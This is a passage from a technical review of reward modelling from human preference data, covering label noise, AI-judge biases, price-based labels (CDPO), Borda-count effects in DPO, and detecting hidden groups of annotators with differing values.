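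A control with random strength rankings beat the main Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref's own test pairs but did not improve the RewardBench 2 score. A new loss can therefore improve accuracy on data similar to the training data just by reducing overfitting, so studies of strength labels need this kind of control before they can credit the labels with a gain.

### Wrong labels and shrinking gaps

Reward models can work even when single labels are noisy. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in some pairs from four preference datasets. They report that accuracy held up until 30 to 40% of the labels were wrong. With 30% wrong, models of up to 7 billion parameters kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

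Guessing already gives 50% accuracy, so a model at the lower end of that range may do little better than chance. If its best accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of that would leave it at about 55%. Most of the models, however, lost less than a tenth of their accuracy.

The reason is that random errors shrink reward gaps without reversing them. If a share f of labels is wrong, a response that wins with probability p appears to win with probability

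f + (1 − 2f)p.

The observed win rate stays above one half whenever the true win rate p does, as long as the fraction of flipped labels f is below one half. With 30% of labels flipped, A's win rate against C appears to be 65% instead of 88%. The estimated gap falls from 2 to 0.63 between A and C, and from 1 to 0.37 between A and B. The order A, B, C stays the same, but all three responses look close in quality.

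Shen and colleagues observed the same shrinking in their models: as the researchers flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. Accuracy doesn't measure this shrinking, since it depends only on which response scores higher. *Aligning to Illusions* similarly reports that reward models learned from unstable labels with no visible change in standard metrics. So a test of graded feedback that measures only accuracy misses much of the effect of noise on the size of the gaps.

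These results apply to random errors. If graders are systematically biased, for example towards longer responses, more data only reinforces that bias in the model.

### Rating, ranking and the number of levels

The form that annotators fill in may also affect how good their grades are. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, October 2026) compared six forms in a study from 2022. The 360 participants guided a program towards better text summaries or better colours in a photograph. Some rated one result at a time, some chose between two, and others rated or ranked several at once. One form combined ranking with rating by letting participants place results on labelled levels, leave gaps between them and declare ties.

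Rating one result at a time did worst. Participants needed more rounds than with pairwise choices and spent longer on each result. But when several results were on the screen, rating and ranking did not differ clearly in time, number of rounds or satisfaction. Seeing the alternatives side by side seems to have mattered more than whether people scored or ranked them. Participants who had to rank without ties chose "I don't know" more often, which suggests that forcing people to rank hides indifference.

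Ou and colleagues recommend the combined form. It clearly did best for photographs, both in participants' own ratings and in the preferences the program inferred. The evidence is mixed for summaries, where its lead over the other two ranking forms was not significant and the program inferred higher values from pairwise choices. The study shows which forms are practical, but not which grades are most repeatable, because no participant judged the same results again as a reliability check.

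Under the ordered-logit model, we can calculate how many levels are worth having. For two equally good responses, a scale with k equally common levels provides a share of

1 − 1/k²

of the information in an exact report of the perceived gap. The binary label's 75% rises to 89% with three levels, 94% with four and 97% with six. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first one or two extra levels, and a scale with more than about six adds almost nothing near a tie. Extra levels help more when the gap is large, but only if annotators can use them consistently.

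### Grades from AI judges

Language models supply many of the grades in this field, including all the scores in UltraFeedback. With suitable settings, a model gives nearly the same grade each time, so repeating the question is a weak test of reliability. A better test is to change something that shouldn't affect the grade and check whether the grade changes.

Jha had three open models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, judge 2,500 MultiPref pairs twice, with the responses in opposite orders. The judges reversed their preference in 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of pairs. The output format had an even larger effect. Jha asked one judge for a bare label and for the same label inside a structured data format, and the two verdicts matched on only 47.2% of 500 pairs. Of the reversals, 146 moved from the first response to the second and only three moved the other way, so averaging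 over more pairs would not remove the bias.

These are fairly small models, and stronger judges may be more consistent. But a consistent judge can still miss what people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues used a standard prompt from Arena-Hard and found that the AI judge named a winner in 73.8% of strongly contested MultiPref pairs, about as often as in pairs where people agreed (73.1%). The judge also favored some reasonable strategies over others. For ambiguous questions, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings, but 6.9 to those that asked for clarification.

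AI grades are a particularly poor substitute for human grades when the right answer depends on the individual user. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge given the user's stored facts and the same two responses predicted the user's choice in only 59.6% of the "much better" pairs. It chose personalised answers far more often than the users did, and it had no information about when a user wanted an answer that left the stored facts out.

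## What graded and ranked answers reveal about people's values

More data reduces the noise in chosen-rejected pairs but can't supply information the pairs never contained. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that comparisons record only how often people prefer one response to another for a given prompt. A Bradley-Terry model learns the rewards whose predictions come closest to those frequencies. The frequencies may not show why people disagree, or how much an improvement on one prompt matters compared with an improvement on another.

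### A medical error against two points of style

Whitfill and Slocum compare two models on three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous error on a medical question, and model B writes slightly better on the other two prompts. B wins two of the three comparisons. But if avoiding the error is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, A is better by 100 to 0.4.

The argument starts from the developer's goal of producing the best model overall. If the developer can rank whole models consistently, following the standard axioms of expected-utility theory, then a model's value is a sum, over prompts, of the rewards of its responses.

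The next premise is that training involves trade-offs. A model has limited capacity and has to stay close to its starting point, so improving some responses makes others worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation pairs during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss.

A binary label records only which response to a given prompt is better. Suppose model A answers one prompt better and model B answers another better, and two developers disagree about which prompt matters more. If they agree on every comparison, they supply identical data, so any training method gives them the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

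The proof is sound, but it assumes noise-free labels. It also matters less for a model that can give a good response to nearly every prompt, because it faces fewer trade-offs.

### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask labellers for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five labellers priced more than 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The labellers said that naming a price made each label take 6 to 10% longer. One labeller would pay 6.34 to get a full answer about data structures instead of a response that consisted only of "#NAME?". A more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13.

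Their training method, CDPO (cardinal direct preference optimisation), has the loss

(d − w)²,

where d is the gap between the implicit rewards of the better and worse responses and w is the price. At a gap of zero, the push is proportional to the price, so it is 49 times as strong for the first example as for the second. DPO pushes both pairs equally. Whitfill and Slocum prove that fitting rewards to prices in this way leads to the best feasible model, provided that the prices are accurate and cover every prompt and response.

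In Whitfill and Slocum's most direct test, labellers priced responses from two models that differed on only three prompts, and also said which model they preferred overall. CDPO put more weight on a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The percentages imply that the labeller was indifferent in 12 of these, and that CDPO was right in 32 of the others and DPO in 4. This is good evidence that people's prices match their overall judgements. CDPO's advantage may be somewhat overstated, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising.

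They also trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on the real prices. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs on which the model favoured the preferred response, first counting all pairs equally and then weighting them by price.

| β | DPO, equal | CDPO, equal | DPO, by price | CDPO, by price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 47.2 | 75.6 |
| 0.1 | 51.1 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
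| 0.25 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 22.8 | 28.2 |

At every setting, CDPO did better than DPO on the pairs that labellers cared about. Both methods did much worse than guessing at β = 0.25 and barely beat it at β = 0.1, the setting used for the main results. At that main setting, CDPO was ahead on pairs that differed in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and behind on pairs that differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%). On Arena-Hard, CDPO won 5.9% of comparisons and DPO won 3.8%, a gap of about one and a half standard errors. The prices seem to have redirected training as intended, but the evidence that they produced a better chat model is weak.

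### What the prices measure

The labellers never actually paid anything, but Whitfill and Slocum cite experimental economics for the view that stated and actual payments are usually similar. That research can't show whether a labeller's price is a good measure of harm to someone else, such as a user who follows bad medical advice. The theory also assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the person who spends it.

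Prices from different people are also hard to compare. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's prices by their standard deviation, which stops a wealthy or extravagant labeller from dominating. But each training pair had only one labeller. If one person got medical questions and another got questions of style, this step would make their typical prices equal and remove the difference between the two kinds of question that the prices are meant to capture. Assigning prompts at random would largely prevent this. On a separate set of shared pairs, the labellers agreed only about 67% of the time.

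A more basic objection is that developers may not need prices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose less consistently when two responses are close in value to them, so the noise in their choices already shows how strong their preferences are. The impossibility proof doesn't apply to such data.

Whitfill and Slocum reply with two comparisons on which nearly everyone would agree. One pairs an answer containing an obvious spelling mistake with the same answer corrected, and the other pairs dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. If 99% of people choose the better response in both cases, the Bradley-Terry model assigns both a gap of 4.6. This reply is convincing because people can be as sure about a trivial difference as about a vital one.

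Their other arguments are weaker. They point out that most pairs have only one label, which can't show how often people prefer one answer to the other, but a reward model also learns from similar pairs. They also found that the prices don't follow a logistic distribution, but the Bradley-Terry model assumes that distribution only for the noise within a pair, not for the true gaps across pairs.

### A strong minority against a weak majority

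The same problem arises when people with different values judge one pair. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe a population in which 70% slightly prefer one response, with a reward gap of 1, and 30% strongly prefer the other. If the minority's gap is 3, the average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the minority's choice has the higher average reward. But the majority's choice wins

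0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−3) = 53%

of the comparisons. Even if the minority's gap grew to 10, it would still win 51%.

This happens because the logistic function flattens out. Someone who already picks a response 95% of the time can hardly pick it more often, however much more they come to care. Aouad and colleagues show that when the differences between responses are normally distributed, the fitted reward is a weighted average of people's tastes, with less weight on people who choose consistently. The weight depends on p(1 − p), where p is a person's chance of choosing the first response. That product is 0.20 when the person's rewards for the two responses differ by 1, and 0.05 when they differ by 3.

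Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can reliably find the response with the highest average utility, however many people take part. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and people choose the better response 99.3% of the time when the two responses differ by a full point, then in the worst case the best response has at least 2.5 times the average utility of the one the method picks.

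If tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, however, the majority's choice also has the higher average reward. Aouad and colleagues use this in their sign estimator, which fits which response the majority prefers in each pair and ignores the size of the majority. In a simulation with artificial personas, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. Binary pairs can therefore be enough to rank responses by average reward, but a developer can't verify the symmetry from those pairs alone.

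### Why DPO follows the Borda count

When there are more than two responses, a Bradley-Terry model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average win rate against the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for reward models in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extended the result to DPO's implicit rewards in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*.

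The reason is short. Let p(y, y′) be the share of people who prefer response y to y′, and suppose that every pair is equally common in the data. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which requires

Σ p(y, y′) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

where both sums run over all the other responses. The model therefore has to match each response's total wins. Adding one half to both sides, for a comparison of y with itself, makes the right-hand side the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher reward. This holds whether the wins come from one kind of person or from several with opposite tastes.

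Shirali and colleagues show how this can favour a middle response. Three equally large groups give summaries of different lengths these rewards:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so DPO ranks it first. DPO learns a gap of only 0.013 in favour of the medium summary, so the larger error is that it treats all three summaries as nearly equal when their average rewards differ by 0.33.

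The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 Pew survey questions. In 20% of them, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons changed the Borda order. Average rewards don't depend on this choice.

Different labelling instructions can have the same effect as different tastes. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for a model trained on both. Recording which instruction each annotator followed would let a developer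 train separate models and decide how to combine them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Hypothetical prices could make this worse, since annotators can exaggerate them without penalty.

### Two populations with the same pairwise results

Pairs can hide groups with different values, as well as average rewards. Suppose people judge three replies to a business plan: a blunt one, a warm one and a mixed one that combines criticism and praise. The table shows two possible populations.

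| Ranking, best to worst | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt, mixed, warm | 50% | – |
| Warm, mixed, blunt | 50% | – |
| Mixed, blunt, warm | – | 25% |
| Mixed, warm, blunt | – | 25% |
| Blunt, warm, mixed | – | 25% |
| Warm, blunt, mixed | – | 25% |

Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both populations, so no number of anonymous pairs can distinguish them. Full rankings can, because everyone in population 1 ranks the mixed reply second, while in population 2 half the people rank it first and half rank it last, perhaps because they want a clear verdict. Asking people only for their favourite of the three would also work, since nobody in population 1 would choose the mixed reply and half of population 2 would.

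Collecting rankings isn't enough to show that a population is divided if the developer then fits a single reward for each response. The Plackett-Luce model would place the mixed reply 0.35 above the other two in population 1 and 0.25 below them in population 2. This difference between the populations would look like a difference in the reply's quality, and neither population would appear divided.

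Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a general version of this result for noisy choices. They represent each person's values as a list of weights on features of a response, such as relevance or style. If half the population has one list of weights and the other half has the same list with every sign reversed, choices between any two responses split evenly, because σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, just as they would if nobody had any preference.

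A choice among three responses breaks this symmetry. Suppose half of the people give A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the other half give them 0, 1 and 2. People still split evenly between any two responses, but A, B and C are the favourites of 38%, 24% and 38% of people. If people had no preferences, each response would be the favourite of a third. How often people choose the middle response therefore shows whether the population is divided.

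To show that choices among three or more options determine the whole distribution of weights, Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues from 2012. It assumes that

- rewards are weighted sums of known features,
- each person's choices follow the Plackett-Luce model,
- extreme weights are rare enough,
- the features vary freely in the data, and
- the responses people see don't depend on their values.

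These assumptions are strong, especially the one about noise. People who are in a blunt mood some days and a warm mood on others could produce the same rankings as population 1. The theorem rules this out by fixing the form of each person's noise in advance.

### Finding the groups in practice

Chidambaram and colleagues' training method, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each group and training one language model per group, giving more weight to annotators who probably belong to it. They tested it on simulated people, each with one of three personalities, who each made one choice between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The first two personalities were exact opposites. The table shows how often, in percent, the best model for each personality favoured the right phrase.

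| Training | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| DPO with known personalities | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Choices among three phrases helped with the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but gave less than a third of the improvement that came from knowing each person's group. Each three-way choice also provides more data, because it rejects two phrases instead of one, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this extra data from the effect of identifiability.

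Another way to find groups is to track which answers came from the same person. In population 1, everyone who prefers the blunt reply to the mixed one also prefers the mixed reply to the warm one, while nobody in population 2 has both preferences. Two linked comparisons per person would be enough to distinguish these populations. In general, the number of comparisons each person must make grows with the number of features in the reward model, which can be in the thousands for a language model.

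Ignoring such groups can harm the smaller ones. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) experimented with simulated opinions from several countries. They found that DPO increased the reward gaps for majority opinions, while the gaps for the least common opinions became more negative.

### Lasting disagreement, noise and indifference

When people split evenly between two answers, they may be divided, unsure or indifferent. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which extra questions distinguish these cases. The table shows three populations that all split evenly when they have to choose.

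| Population | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking each person the same question twice shows whether disagreement between people is lasting, and allowing a "no preference" answer shows indifference. A developer needs both methods to distinguish noise, lasting disagreement and indifference. Averaging more labels helps with noise, and personalised models suit lasting disagreement. If people are indifferent or can't compare the responses, the developer may need to ask a better question.

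More generally, Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement by how much people's average answers vary, with answers coded as 1 and −1. They prove that this measure equals twice the difference between the first two columns of the table. If two people disagree 40% of the time and the same person changes their answer 25% of the time, lasting disagreement is 0.30. Two equal camps whose members never change their answers would score 1.

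The proof assumes that people answer independently the second time. Someone who remembers the first answer will probably repeat it, which makes noise look like a firm preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data built to match the theory. They also stress that lasting disagreement can come from different readings of the instructions rather than different values. Similarly, "no preference" may cover ties, refusals and incomparable responses.

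### Repeated choices as a substitute for grades

Repeated choices can also show how strongly each person feels, if the noise in those choices follows the Bradley-Terry model. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) calculates how many repeats a developer needs to rank options by average utility.

If a person chooses the first response with probability p, that person's reward gap is log[p/(1 − p)]. One comparison per person reveals only the average of p across the population. Two per person also reveal the average of p², three the average of p³, and so on. The logarithm can't be written as a finite sum of such powers, so no fixed number of comparisons per person is enough to find the average reward gap in every population. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number needed grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference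 in average utility the developer wants to detect, so halving Δ adds only a constant number of comparisons per person.

One of their estimators replaces a person's w wins in n comparisons with

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − w)),

and averages the result over people. An empty sum counts as zero. In the example with a weak majority of 70% and a strong minority of 30%, the average points to the wrong response until each person has judged the same pair eight times.

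Another estimator randomly varies the number of comparisons per person, so most people answer only a few times. In one of Aiyer and Shao's simulations, it needed an average of 1 to 2.24 comparisons per person. Even so, few people would judge the same pair several times without remembering their earlier answers. Early Chatbot Arena data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user across all questions.

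Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of different questions answered by the same person, so no question has to be asked twice. The model predicts how a person's answers are related. They use it to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, then correct the DPO loss to account for that variation. In a small simulation, the correction moved the DPO-trained model towards the responses with the highest average reward.

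Shirali and colleagues offer an exact method for cases where the developer knows each annotator's group and the groups are equally large. One member of each group judges every pair, and training uses only the unanimous verdicts. The odds of a unanimous verdict for one response over the other are the exponential of the summed reward gaps, so they favour the response with the higher average reward. In the example with three summaries, 73% of unanimous verdicts correctly favour the long summary over the medium one. But the three groups agree only 9% of the time, so 91% of the comparisons are discarded. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best model must discard disagreements like this.

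### Which data each conclusion needs

The table lists the simplest data that could support each conclusion, and the main assumption behind it.

| Conclusion | Data | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| How often people prefer a response | Anonymous pairs | Representative annotators |
| Which response has the higher average reward | Anonymous pairs | Tastes are symmetric around the average |
| The same, for any mix of tastes | Repeated choices by identified annotators | Noise reflects strength |
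| Which hidden groups exist | Choices among three, or many linked pairs per annotator | A known form of noise |
| Whether disagreement lasts | Repeated choices by identified annotators | Independent answers |
| Whether people are indifferent | A "no preference" option | People use it when they are indifferent |
| Which prompts matter most | Grades on a common scale | Grades are comparable across prompts and people |

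Only the last conclusion clearly requires grades. Repeated choices can't replace them, because people will choose correct spelling as consistently as correct medical advice. Ordinary strength labels may not be enough either, since "much better" can describe a large improvement to an unimportant answer. Annotators would have to say how much the improvement matters, in money or by comparison with a fixed reference improvement, which Whitfill and Slocum also tried for part of their dataset.

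Recording who gave each label is probably the cheapest addition, because a developer who pays annotators usually has this information already. Anonymous identifiers are enough to link a person's answers. Repeating questions and asking people to choose among three responses cost more, but a developer could do both only for a sample of prompts on which people often disagree.
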